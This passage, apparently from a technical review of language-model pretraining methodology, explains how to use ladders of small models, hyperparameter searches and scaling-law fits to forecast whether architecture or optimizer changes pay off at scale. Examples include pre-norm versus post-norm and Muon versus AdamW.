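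The table uses these relations and the two measured shares to give rough estimates of the median gap, in bits per character, between the best setting a search finds and the true optimum. The estimates assume γ is 2 at 4 million parameters and 1 at 134 million.

| Random settings tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 0.1 | 0.032 |
| 16 | 0.054 | 0.002 |
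| 64 | 0.014 | less than 0.001 |
| 256 | 0.003 | less than 0.001 |

These figures leave out the variation between seeds, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the smallest gaps, but they still help explain why 16 settings per size were too few. With 16 settings, the smallest model's loss would be about 0.05 too high and the larger model's almost right, so the fitted curve would be too steep.

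Models became less sensitive to their hyperparameters only when model size and training tokens grew together. Training a small model for longer lowered its loss but hardly narrowed the gap between good and mediocre settings. These models did not use μP, and Lourie and colleagues note that the pattern might change with it. They also tried to predict from small models how the relationship between hyperparameters and loss changes with size. Letting the best settings vary with size seemed to improve the predictions, but no formula described the relationship well, so they searched each size separately.

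### How too little tuning favours one method

Having too few tuning runs hurts some methods more than others. Suppose a baseline and a candidate have the same best achievable loss at every size, but good settings are half as common for the candidate. If a researcher tries 16 random settings for each method, then by the same estimates the candidate's best result would be about 0.05 bits per character worse than the baseline's at 4 million parameters, but only 0.007 worse at 134 million.

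Lack of tuning can make a candidate method look worse than it is if the researcher has only the smallest rung, because the candidate loses a comparison that should be a tie. With two rungs, the same lack of tuning can make the method look better than it is, because it seems to be catching up and a line through the two results would predict that it overtakes the baseline in larger models.

With 256 settings for each method, the difference at 4 million parameters falls to about 0.003. The researcher could also give the candidate more runs than the baseline, because an equal number of runs leaves the method that is harder to tune further from its optimum.

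### Dividing the runs among the rungs

Thorough hyperparameter searches are practical on very small models. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Trying 256 settings at each of their four smallest sizes would therefore take a third of the compute of one billion-parameter run. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single GPU.

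They also propose a way to divide a fixed tuning budget among the rungs. It combines three quantities for each rung: the cost of a run, c; the effective number of hyperparameters, γ; and the leverage, h, which is the change in the forecast when that rung's result changes by one unit. If M is the number of runs on a rung and A is a constant for how widely the losses spread, the rung contributes |h|·A·M^(−2/γ) to the forecast's error. The total error is lowest when an extra unit of compute would reduce it equally on every rung, which gives

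M = (2·|h|·A / (γ·λ·c))^(γ/(γ+2)),

where λ is the same for all rungs and makes the total cost match the budget.

The example has four rungs, each using four times as much compute as the one before, and a target one step above the top rung. The table applies the formula to a compute budget equal to 2,000 of the smallest runs, assuming the losses have the same spread on every rung.

| Cost of one run | Size of leverage | Effective hyperparameters | Runs | Share of budget |
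|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 264 | 13% |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 26 | 21% |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 66% |

An equal split would allow about 23 runs per rung. In this calculation, the formula's split makes the forecast's error about 70 percent smaller, mainly because it allows many more runs on the rung that uses the least compute per run.

Lourie and colleagues have not yet tested the scheme in an experiment, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. The derivation ignores seed noise, so it predicts gains from extra runs that noise would hide. It also assumes the scaling law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which requires a known irreducible loss. If a team has to estimate that constant too, it needs the middle rungs to see how the line bends, so trying only one random setting on the second rung would be a serious mistake. Finally, the derivation takes the compute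 for a run as proportional to model size, although at constant tokens per parameter it grows with the square of model size. The formula still works if c is the actual compute for a run, as in the table.

### Pre-norm against post-norm

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on a question about Transformer design that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. Transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through the network to a standard size. The original design of 2017 normalizes the running total after each block adds its output, an arrangement called *post-norm*. In 2018, Baevski and Auli normalized the input to each block instead, which is *pre-norm*. If h is the running total and F is the block, the two rules are

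post-norm: h_new = Norm(h + F(h))

pre-norm: h_new = h + F(Norm(h)).

A year later, Nguyen and Salazar favoured pre-norm in most settings but found post-norm better for machine translation with plentiful data. In 2020, Xiong and colleagues largely settled the question by showing in theory that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training. Its advantage is greatest in deep networks, which take a lot of compute to test.

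For the small-scale version, the group trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They drew the number of layers and attention heads at random, along with the other seven settings. They did 128 runs at each size for pre-norm. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they did 511 runs at the smallest size, 512 at the middle one and 128 at the largest. They fit their predictions on the two smaller sizes and tested them on the largest. Together, the runs used as much compute as training a billion-parameter model about 4.6 times, and the test runs at 134 million parameters made up 4 of that 4.6.

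They examined the results with four diagnostics. The first tested whether the search had come close to the optimum, in which case the best losses should be distributed as the bowl shape predicts. Pre-norm passed easily, while post-norm passed only among a smaller share of its best runs. At 134 million parameters, the group fitted the predicted shape to the best half of the pre-norm runs but only to the best tenth of the post-norm runs.

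They next checked whether tuning became easier as models grew, because if it didn't, settings found on small models might not carry over to large ones. At each larger size, more of the pre-norm runs came close to the best loss. Post-norm improved only slightly, and many of its runs still clustered around a clearly worse loss.

The third diagnostic was whether a lower loss still meant a more capable model. The group plotted loss against accuracy on several multiple-choice tests, including one of easy science questions. Models of both designs and all sizes followed the same trend, so loss was a fair basis for comparing them. All the models had trained on the same data, and the group does not expect the relationship to hold if the data changes.

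Finally, they fitted separate scaling laws to the pre-norm and post-norm models. The fit was very close for pre-norm but worse for post-norm, which they suspect needed still more tuning.

Pre-norm had the lower loss curve over the whole range of sizes tested. The forecast for much larger models depended on how the irreducible loss was fitted. With a separate irreducible loss for each design, post-norm was forecast to overtake pre-norm somewhere beyond the largest model tested. Pre-norm stayed ahead, and its lead grew, when the two designs shared the same value. Both fits predicted the losses at 134 million parameters about equally well, so these experiments don't show which forecast is right.

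Sharing the constant makes good theoretical sense. If it represents the unpredictability of text, as Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it, it should not depend on where a network normalizes its values. The fitted constant is also unstable because extrapolation magnifies small errors in the losses. It varied widely when Lourie and colleagues refitted one design to different random samples of runs. Incomplete tuning could also have contributed to the predicted crossover, since it would raise post-norm's loss most in the smallest models and make its curve too steep.

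They chose pre-norm because it did better where they had data and was easier to tune at every stage. Ease of tuning matters because a design that is better in theory is of little use if nobody can find good settings for it. But they knew the accepted answer before they began, so the exercise shows that small runs can reproduce a known result, and is weaker evidence that such runs would have settled the dispute in 2018.

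### The smallest useful rung

Reflection AI found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, and all of these models are smaller than that. The two findings are compatible because the groups were looking for effects of different sizes, in different models and with different amounts of tuning.

Reflection AI tested many small changes to one recipe and treated compute-efficiency changes of less than 5 percent as indistinguishable from noise. With Kaplan and colleagues' fitted exponent of 0.05, a 5 percent gain lowers the loss by only 0.24 percent. For a model with a loss of 1 bit per character, that is 0.0024 bits, slightly less than the estimated shortfall from tuning a 4-million-parameter model with 256 random settings. Very small models could still reveal a large difference, such as the one between pre-norm and post-norm, but they would be useless for most of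 the changes Beam's developers wanted to test.

The models also had little in common. Lourie and colleagues trained ordinary dense Transformers on 32 tokens per parameter. Most layers in Beam's architecture have 256 experts, 8 of which process each token, and its ladder used about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. Beam's developers also tested changes to the data, and Lourie and colleagues don't claim that their method works for those.

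Undertuning could explain part of the missing signal. Reflection AI fitted its formula to six trial values per model size, far fewer than hundreds of random settings, and a small error in the formula would hurt the smallest models most. But the company reports its finding as practical experience and does not describe a supporting experiment. Nobody has tested whether a thorough search would recover the signal in small models of Beam's type.

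The answer would make a large difference to the compute needed for tuning. At Beam's ratio of tokens to parameters, trying 256 settings on a model with 34 million active parameters would take about 0.05 percent of the target run's compute. Trying as many on a model with 0.5 billion active parameters would take 12 percent, more than the whole example ladder uses, although a model of that size should need fewer attempts.

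### Tuning the baseline and the candidate equally

A team that has spent years improving its standard recipe will usually have tuned it much better than any new rival, so a comparison can make the rival look worse than it is. The opposite mistake is also common in published research, where undertuned AdamW baselines have inflated the speed-ups claimed for new optimizers. To avoid both mistakes, a team can give each method its own hyperparameter search and its own rules for scaling the resulting values to larger models.

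*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna et al., 2026) does this for several Transformer variants. One variant adds a *boundary operator*, which normalizes the running total at certain points in the network and adds back the output of its early layers. This hardly changes the amount of computation. Another variant also grows during training. It starts with two copies of its middle section and switches to four partway through, so that it uses less compute early on, when it may not yet be able to use the extra depth.

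The group claims that these changes improve the scaling exponent, so that their advantage grows with compute. Such a claim is especially vulnerable to bad tuning, so they fitted a complete recipe for each architecture in four steps:

- They tuned the hyperparameters one at a time on a small model, which has 210 million parameters in the standard version, and then went through them all again. This took about 144 runs for each variant and 128 for the standard Transformer.
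- They varied model size at five compute budgets to find the best number of tokens per parameter.
- For variants that grow, they looked for the best moment to do so.
- They repeated the learning-rate sweep on slightly larger models and fitted a power law for how the best rate falls with model size.

The table gives the resulting rules for three of the architectures, with their compute efficiency relative to the standard Transformer.

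| | Standard Transformer | With boundary operator | With operator and growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Exponent of learning rate in model size | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Compute efficiency at 10^18 FLOPs | 1 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| Compute efficiency at 10^20 FLOPs | 1 | 1.25 | 1.55 |

Treating architectures equally here means applying the same procedure to each, even though the resulting settings differ. Chen and colleagues kept the ratio of tokens to parameters constant within each ladder and compared the ladders at equal compute, because giving every architecture 5 tokens per parameter would have favoured the standard Transformer.

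They also trained the variants with the standard Transformer's hyperparameters instead of tuning each one separately, and the small model's loss rose by 0.007 to 0.013. For the boundary operator the increase was 0.008, about a third of its advantage at that size. Across the whole ladder, the operator still helped with the borrowed hyperparameters, but its advantage stayed roughly constant instead of growing with compute.

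A different shortcut, keeping each architecture's own hyperparameters fixed at every size, exaggerated how quickly the variants' advantage over the standard Transformer grew with size. The standard model's best learning rate falls most steeply with size, so a fixed rate harms it most. According to the fitted rules, a rate chosen at 210 million parameters is 5.6 times too high for the standard model at 1.8 billion, and 3.6 times too high for the model with the boundary operator.

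Tuning this carefully takes a lot of compute. The first step alone used nearly twice as much as the largest run on a ladder. Later steps could be simpler, because few settings needed to change with size. For the standard Transformer, once the learning rate followed its rule, also adjusting the weight decay or the output multiplier changed compute efficiency by at most 3 percent.

As a final test, Chen and colleagues trained a growing model that reached 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest runs in their fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than forecast. They estimated its compute efficiency at 1.8, which is consistent with an advantage that keeps growing. They did not train a standard Transformer with that much compute, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the baseline's curve and assuming that both architectures have the same irreducible loss.

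## Turning loss curves into a decision

Once a team has tuned the baseline and the candidate on every rung, it must decide whether to include the change in the target run. It fits a curve to the baseline's losses, converts each of the candidate's losses into compute efficiency, and looks at how that efficiency changes from rung to rung. It can then accept the change, reject it or train another rung.

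### From loss to compute efficiency

Reflection AI fits a separate baseline curve for each validation dataset, which is text kept out of training:

L_base(C) = a·C^b + c.

C is compute, c is the fitted irreducible loss, and b is negative. Suppose the candidate reaches a loss L with compute C. Solving the baseline's equation for the compute at which it would reach the same loss gives ((L − c)/a)^(1/b), so the candidate's compute efficiency is

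CE = (1/C)·((L − c)/a)^(1/b).

A value above 1 is an improvement. Because the formula divides by the candidate's own compute, a new layer that adds 20 percent to the FLOPs has to lower the loss enough to offset the extra compute. The formula works only when L is above c, because the baseline's fitted curve stays above c no matter how much compute is used.

If b is −0.10, for example, a candidate whose reducible loss is 1 percent lower than the baseline's has a compute efficiency of 0.99^(−10), or 1.11.

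Reflection AI accepts a change if it reliably raises compute efficiency across rungs without harming training stability or results on downstream tests. It attributes differences of less than 5 percent to noise from seeds and sampling. A new classifier for sorting web pages by quality passed, with an average compute efficiency over the ladder of 1.35 on general web text, compared with a widely used open classifier. Only the English web data differed between the two ladders, so the company expected no change on scientific text and code and used them as controls.

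### A lead that shrinks

An invented baseline has the loss curve L = 1.70 + 1.30·C^(−0.10), and the target run is at C = 1,000. The team trains a candidate on three rungs.

| Compute C | Baseline loss | Candidate loss | Compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 2.957 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2.733 | 2.712 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 2.520 | 2.514 | 1.08 |

On the middle rung, for example, ((2.712 − 1.70)/1.30)^(−10) is 12.2, so the baseline would need 12.2 units of compute to match the candidate's loss at 10.

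If both methods follow power laws with the same irreducible loss, the logarithm of compute efficiency is linear in the logarithm of compute. In a least-squares fit to the three points, compute efficiency falls by 12 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, reaching 1 at about C = 380 and 0.95 at C = 1,000. The methods' exponents differ very little, at 0.094 for the candidate and 0.100 for the baseline.

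This change would pass a test on any single rung, even the largest, where the gain is 8 percent. It would also pass on the average gain over the ladder, a factor of 1.23, and under a literal reading of Reflection AI's rule, because the gain exceeds 5 percent on all three rungs. But the trend is a reason to reject it, because at C = 1,000 the baseline would need only about 95 percent of the candidate's compute. Reflection AI says it measures the trend, and it has another chance to notice the decline when it trains bundled changes on the next rung.

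When efficiency is flat or rising, the decision hardly depends on extrapolation. A falling trend is harder to judge because the forecast may be close to 1, in which case whether another rung is worth training depends on how precise the forecast is.

### How far small errors move the forecast

For a least-squares line, Lourie and colleagues calculate the leverage of rung j as

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S.

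K is the number of rungs, u_j is the logarithm of rung j's compute, ū is the average of the u_j, u* is the logarithm of the target's compute, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the u_j from ū. With three rungs equally spaced in log compute and a target one step above the largest, the leverages are −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3, from the smallest rung to the largest.

The next table repeats the worked example with an error of 0.005 nats in one candidate loss at a time. Without any error, the forecast is 0.95.

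| Rung with the error | Forecast if its loss is 0.005 lower | Forecast if its loss is 0.005 higher |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| C = 10 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| C = 100 | 1.03 | 0.87 |

An error on the top rung affects the forecast most. That rung has the most leverage, and its reducible loss is the smallest, so the same error in nats becomes a larger error in compute efficiency. If all three losses are off by 0.005 in the least favourable directions, the forecast could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.07.

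If the errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.005, the standard error of the forecast is about 9 percent. The candidate then has roughly a 26 percent chance of beating the baseline at the target, so the trend is evidence against it but not conclusive. With the seed variation of 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues reported, the standard error would be about 35 percent and the forecast would be nearly useless. A threshold of 5 percent only makes sense for a team that can measure loss very precisely, because on the top rung it corresponds to a difference of 0.004 nats.

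Another rung at C = 316 would use about a third of the target run's compute and reduce the standard error from 9 to 6 percent. Three more runs of the candidate at C = 100, with different seeds, would use slightly less compute and reduce it to 5 percent. That makes repetition look better, but only if the trend really is straight. The new rung would also show whether the line bends on the way to the target, which no number of repeated runs at C = 100 can do. (These figures treat the baseline's curve as exact. Its errors would add to the uncertainty, and would affect every candidate compared with that curve.)

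The same noise affects which rule a team should use when it tests many changes. Suppose it tests a hundred changes that have no effect at any size. If it accepts every change with a forecast above 1.05, about 29 will pass by luck. If it requires a gain above 5 percent on each of the three rungs instead, fewer than one will pass on average. Requiring agreement between rungs therefore protects well against noise, but not against a real advantage that shrinks with scale, like the one in the example. Applying both rules guards against both risks, but it also rejects some small improvements.

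### Fitting the ratio of losses directly

Instead of calculating compute efficiency, a team can fit the relative scaling law γ·C^Δβ to the ratio of the candidate's losses to the baseline's. The slope Δβ is negative if the candidate improves faster. Held and colleagues prefer a ratio to a difference because a small gap in loss can matter a lot when both losses are low. They also recommend interpreting the slope only if its sign is statistically significant in a bootstrap test, which involves refitting the line to many random samples of the measurements, drawn with replacement, and checking how often the slope changes sign.

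An appendix to their paper uses the method to compare five optimizers. The curves nearly overlap on an ordinary plot of loss against compute, but they separate clearly when the losses are divided by AdamW's. Muon, a newer optimizer, has the largest advantage in small models, though this advantage seems to shrink with scale. AdamC and another variant designed for stability help mainly in larger models. Held and colleagues present the comparison as a demonstration rather than a new finding about optimizers, and all the AdamW variants used hyperparameters chosen for AdamW itself.

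If the team subtracts a shared irreducible loss before dividing, compute efficiency equals the ratio raised to the power 1/b, so the two measures contain the same information. But Held and colleagues' formula has no irreducible loss, so it applies to the whole loss, which can create a false crossover. Suppose a candidate has a compute efficiency of 1.40 at every size. With the invented baseline, the ratio of whole losses is 0.986 at C = 1, 0.988 at C = 10 and 0.989 at C = 100. It rises because the irreducible part, the same for both methods, makes up a growing share of each loss. A line through these points reaches 1 near C = 10^8, which suggests that the candidate will then fall behind, even though its compute efficiency stays at 1.40.

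### A probability instead of a point forecast

*Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single forecast with a probability. The paper studies models that predict what a user will click on or watch next. A company that already runs such a model knows its loss at full scale, so it only needs to forecast the candidate's loss.

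For each proposed change, they train models at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the full scale, shrinking the model and its data together. Compute grows with the product of the two, so the five runs take 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 55 percent of the compute of a full run. This is a much larger share than on a ladder like Beam's, but the forecast has to reach only four times the compute of the largest run. They then fit

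log L = log θ_1 + θ_2·log N + θ_3·log D,

where N is the model size and D the amount of data. If the noise is normally distributed, the forecast log loss follows a Student t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. It is centred on the fitted value and has a width of

σ̂·√(x*ᵀ(XᵀX)^(−1)x*).

Here σ̂ is the scatter of the runs around the fit, X lists the size and data of each run, and x* gives the same for the target. The distribution is wider when the runs scatter more or the target is farther from them. The share of the distribution below 99 percent of the baseline's loss is the probability that the change lowers the loss by more than 1 percent. Chen and colleagues accept a change if this probability exceeds 90 percent.

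They also trained every candidate at full scale to check the rule's decisions. For HSTU, a model that predicts the next film a user will rate, they tested 30 changes, and 11 of them lowered the full-scale loss by more than 1 percent. After five small runs, the rule accepted 10 of those 11. It also accepted two changes it should have rejected, one that lowered the loss by only 0.4 percent and one that raised it by 1 percent.

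The probabilities were less trustworthy than the decisions. For eight of the 30 changes, the estimated probability of passing the 1 percent margin was between about 60 and 80 percent. If those estimates had been right, five or six of the eight would have passed, but only one did.

Some probabilities also changed sharply after one more run. For Wukong, a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, the group used a margin of 0.05 percent because the effects were small. A new learning rate, which did turn out to help, had a 0.1 percent chance of success after four runs and 99.3 percent after five. The probability for replacing one part of the network with attention fell from 92.2 percent to zero, and that change turned out to hurt. Removing several inputs still had a 90.7 percent chance of success after five runs, although it made the full model worse.

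A likely reason is that fitting three coefficients to four runs leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise, so if the runs happen to line up, the fit looks very certain. The three-rung example has the same problem. Its points lie almost exactly on a line, which suggests noise of only 0.4 percent in compute efficiency. The same kind of calculation would give the candidate a 3 percent chance of beating the baseline, compared with 26 percent if the team knows from repeated runs that its losses vary by 0.005. A team could avoid most of this false confidence by measuring the noise once, on repeated baseline runs, and using that value for every candidate.

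A ladder with constant tokens per parameter cannot separate the effects of model size and data, so the regression needs only one coefficient, for compute. That leaves one more degree of freedom for estimating the noise.

### Why long extrapolation is weak

As compute grows, the reducible loss shrinks and the forecast approaches the fitted irreducible loss. Comparing two designs far beyond the data therefore means comparing their estimated irreducible losses, and small models provide little information about these. When Lourie and colleagues refitted the curve for one design to different samples of runs, the fits agreed well near the data but separated further out, where the unstable estimate of irreducible loss dominates.

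The three-rung example shows how this happens. Suppose the team fits the candidate its own curve with its own constant, instead of using the baseline's. With losses L_1, L_2 and L_3 on three equally spaced rungs, the curve that passes through all of them has the constant

c = (L_1·L_3 − L_2²)/(L_1 + L_3 − 2·L_2).

The denominator measures how much the loss curve bends, and here it is only 0.047. An error of 0.005 in the middle loss changes the denominator by 0.010, about a fifth of its value. The table shows the consequences, with the baseline's curve held fixed.

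| Middle loss | Candidate's fitted irreducible loss | Compute efficiency at C = 1,000 | Compute efficiency at C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.707 | 1.86 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 2.712, as measured | 1.68 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 2.717 | 1.40 | 1.15 | 6.6 |

One step beyond the top rung, the error already determines which method seems better. At a million units of compute, the two extreme forecasts differ by a factor of about 40. A worse result on the middle rung also makes the candidate look better at the target, because a higher middle loss makes the curve look straighter, as if the loss still had a long way to fall.

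The separate fit to the measured losses predicts that the candidate falls behind the baseline and then overtakes it again beyond C = 10^10. That second crossover comes entirely from the 0.02 difference between the two constants, 1.68 and 1.70, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in either constant.

Using one constant for both methods removes most of this instability. The team may still have the wrong value, but the error affects both curves in nearly the same way. If the team sets the constant to 1.60 or 1.80 instead of 1.70 and refits the other parameters, the forecast at C = 1,000 is still between 0.94 and 0.95. This is also why the long-range result of the pre-norm comparison depended on whether the two designs shared a constant.

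A shared constant is harder to justify for changes to the training data than for changes to the architecture or the optimizer. A model trained on unlimited legal text and one trained on unlimited web text would not reach the same loss on a validation set of web pages, so their loss curves may have different floors. In that case a team has little choice but to train a rung close to the target scale.

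Chen and colleagues instead average over many plausible values of the constant. They put a prior distribution on the floor, the exponent and the noise, then use a sampling algorithm to draw thousands of curves consistent with both the data and the prior. The share of curves that beat the baseline at the target is the probability of improvement. This method represents the uncertainty well if the prior is reasonable. But with only a few small runs, the data hardly constrain the floor, so the answer for a distant target depends heavily on the prior.

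### The choice of formula

Leaving out the irreducible loss makes the fit more stable but biases it. A pure power law fitted to the invented baseline's three losses accounts for 99.8 percent of the variation in log loss (R² = 0.998). Yet at C = 1,000 it predicts a loss of 2.305, while the true value is 2.352. The baseline would need twice the compute to reach the predicted loss. The error is also more than seven times the candidate's lead on the top rung, so a high R² doesn't guarantee that a formula is accurate enough for a close decision.

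Much of this bias cancels if a team extrapolates the baseline and the candidate with the same formula. But the main method of Chen and colleagues compares a forecast for the candidate with a measured loss for the baseline, so the bias remains. If their loss curves flatten as they approach a floor, the pure power law makes every candidate look better than it is. That could partly explain why so many changes with a probability of 60 to 80 percent fell short. They could test this by forecasting the baseline's loss with the same procedure and comparing it with the measured loss.

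Any smooth formula can also fail at the bottom of a ladder. When Chen and colleagues added each film's genre to the text given to a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, the model got much worse and its losses no longer followed a power law. They suspect that the model was too small to use the extra text, which made its input about 30 percent longer. Bigger models in the study followed a power law even with the genres added. A team that sees such a break can drop the smallest rung, but this leaves less data for the fit.

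The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has separate exponents for model size (α) and data (β). If a team divides each compute budget optimally between the two, the reducible loss is a power law in compute with the exponent αβ/(α + β). On a ladder with constant tokens per parameter, if α and β differ, the term with the smaller exponent gradually makes up more of the reducible loss and the slope flattens. A straight-line forecast would miss this. When Lourie and colleagues forced the exponents to be equal, their forecasts became slightly better on the largest model and worse on the middle-sized ones, so their results don't clearly favor either version.

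Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also assumes that extra data helps at the same rate whatever the size of the model. Farseer, a scaling law that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead lets the exponent for data vary with model size. This lets the formula fit more complicated loss surfaces, but it requires more runs than a ladder with one ratio of tokens to parameters provides. For choosing between two methods on such a ladder, a simple curve with a shared constant is usually the most the data can support.

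Even with the same formula and training runs, different fitting choices can produce a different constant. Lourie and colleagues, for example, recorded the loss at eight points in each run and left out the first two, which improved their fit substantially. They also minimized the squared error and restricted the irreducible loss to values between 0 and 1 bit per character.

Few published scaling laws are easy to check on these points. According to Lourie and colleagues, Li and colleagues found many of them hard to reproduce in their 2025 survey, *(Mis)Fitting*, and judged those based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer unreliable. A team that borrows a published exponent usually cannot tell how well the original models were tuned or how much the value depends on fitting choices, so fitting the baseline curve to its own runs is safer.

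## When a ladder changes the decision and when one small run is enough

A ladder is worth its compute only if it sometimes leads a team to a different choice than a single small run would. New optimizers are a good place to look for such cases. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, but researchers claim that many proposed replacements reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times faster. Few developers of large models have switched, although the Kimi K2 team used a variant of Muon.

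*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately. Muon, Soap and Kron are *matrix-based*, meaning they multiply the gradient of a whole weight matrix by other matrices to make the update more even across directions.

### Optimizers whose lead shrinks

The models had about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. The group tuned every optimizer in three stages.

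They first tuned each optimizer in six settings with small models or short runs. They started near the hyperparameters its inventors used and changed one at a time, eight in all for AdamW, keeping a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats and stopping when no change did. Next they identified the hyperparameters whose best values moved with model size or run length, and tuned only those in six larger settings. Muon had one such hyperparameter, the learning rate, and AdamW had four. They then fitted a formula to the twelve sets of results and used it to set the hyperparameters for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They repeated the full search at that size only for AdamW, and the formula's settings came within 0.003 nats of the best loss that search found.

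Much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines. Many earlier comparisons used AdamW settings copied from the GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. For a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the claimed speedups. The Soap paper tuned its baseline separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

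Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair, because the best settings differ between optimizers. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. In one test at 520 million parameters, doubling Soap's learning rate erased its lead over Mars, a variant of AdamW.

The group measured speed as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a rival's loss, divided by the number the rival used. This is compute efficiency at a fixed model size, ignoring any extra computation per step. With every optimizer well tuned, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The matrix-based optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast at 130 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Their extra computation can add as much as 10 percent to each step, which would cancel the advantage at the larger size. The larger Muon model also did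 no better than the AdamW model on standard tests, averaging 66.98 percent against 67.15.

At constant tokens per parameter, the fall from 1.4 to 1.1 is about 12 percent per tenfold increase in compute. A straight line through the two values reaches 1 at roughly 3 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues fitted full scaling laws to 16 runs and forecast that Muon would end slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. The ladder therefore gives a team good reason to hesitate before choosing Muon, which it would have chosen with confidence from the smallest model alone.

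The best optimizer also depended on the ratio of tokens to parameters. The lead of the matrix-based optimizers grew with longer training. Among them, Muon did best at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 160. A ladder at a low ratio could therefore pick the wrong optimizer for a target like Beam, with about 1,000 tokens per parameter, even if the ladder covered a wide range of model sizes. Rankings also changed during training as the learning rate decayed, so the group recommends comparing only finished models.

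### Whether the lead really shrinks

Other groups have reported larger and more durable gains. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) contrast the shrinking lead with two of these results. Chen, Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 that matrix-based optimizers could keep an advantage of about 1.4 times in models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters if their hyperparameters were scaled carefully. Liu and colleagues reported that Muon matched AdamW with 52 percent of the training compute.

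The second result is easier to question because, according to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues shared hyperparameters between the optimizers and compared unfinished runs. The first is harder to dismiss because it covers almost the same range of model sizes, so size alone cannot explain the disagreement. One possible explanation is the formula used to set hyperparameters at 1.2 billion parameters, which nobody checked for Muon with a full search. If the formula suited Muon less well than AdamW, Muon's measured lead would shrink even if its true lead did not.

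Poor settings for Muon could explain part of the decline, but they would have to be much worse than AdamW's to explain all of it. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a fall from 1.4 to 1.1 corresponds to roughly 0.03 nats of loss, ten times the shortfall that the search found for AdamW.

Ramani and Jain looked for an explanation in a much simpler model, *random-feature regression*. Its inputs pass through fixed random features, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. The inputs vary a lot in a few directions and very little in many others. Ordinary gradient descent learns the high-variance directions quickly and the low-variance ones slowly. After t steps with learning rate η, the share of the error left in a direction with variance λ is about (1 − ηλ)^t. A matrix-based optimizer makes the learning speeds more equal, so a larger model can use more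 of its capacity.

Ramani and Jain trained models with 25 to 5,000 features and fitted a power law to the losses of the larger ones. With inputs whose variance falls off about as steeply as in natural language, the exponent was 0.12 for gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. Muon's lead therefore grows with size in this model, the opposite of what happened in the language models. They acknowledge that their framework does not explain the difference.

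Part of the gap between the exponents may come from the experiment's set-up. Gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, which left larger models with more still to learn, whereas larger language models are usually trained for longer. The features were also fixed, while a language model learns its own. The experiment gives a reason an optimizer could change the slope of a loss curve, but it is weak evidence about the direction of the change in large language models.

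### A different winner at each batch size

Some disagreements between optimizer studies come from batch size. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that Mars and AdEMAMix, both variants of AdamW, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues, who used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, think this is largely because Semenov and colleagues did their most careful tuning with batches of 20,000 and 100,000. Mars and AdEMAMix average out noise in the gradient, which helps most when batches are small. Semenov and colleagues also used lower learning rates for their larger models, and carried some of those rates over from smaller models without retuning.

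Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained a small language model on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimizers, retuning each one at every batch size. Soap was best with batches from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012 nats. At 2 million tokens it fell to third, 0.021 nats behind an older matrix-based optimizer called Shampoo. The best optimizer changed in the same way when they replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the size of each weight matrix fixed.

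They explain the reversal with a simple model in which each direction has a curvature h and a gradient noise of variance c for a single example. If w is the distance from the optimum in that direction, B the batch size and z a random number with variance 1, each step gives

w_new = (1 − a·h)·w − a·√(c/B)·z.

Plain gradient descent uses the same step size a in every direction, so it makes slow progress where the curvature is low. Newton's method sets a to η/h, the learning rate divided by the curvature. This makes progress equally fast in every direction, but it also multiplies the noise by 1/h, which is large in flat directions. Gradient descent can therefore do better with small batches, where there are many steps and a lot of noise, while faster progress matters more with large batches, where there are fewer steps and less noise. Dang and colleagues proved that the ranking can reverse even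 when both methods use their best learning rate and momentum (the averaging of recent gradients).

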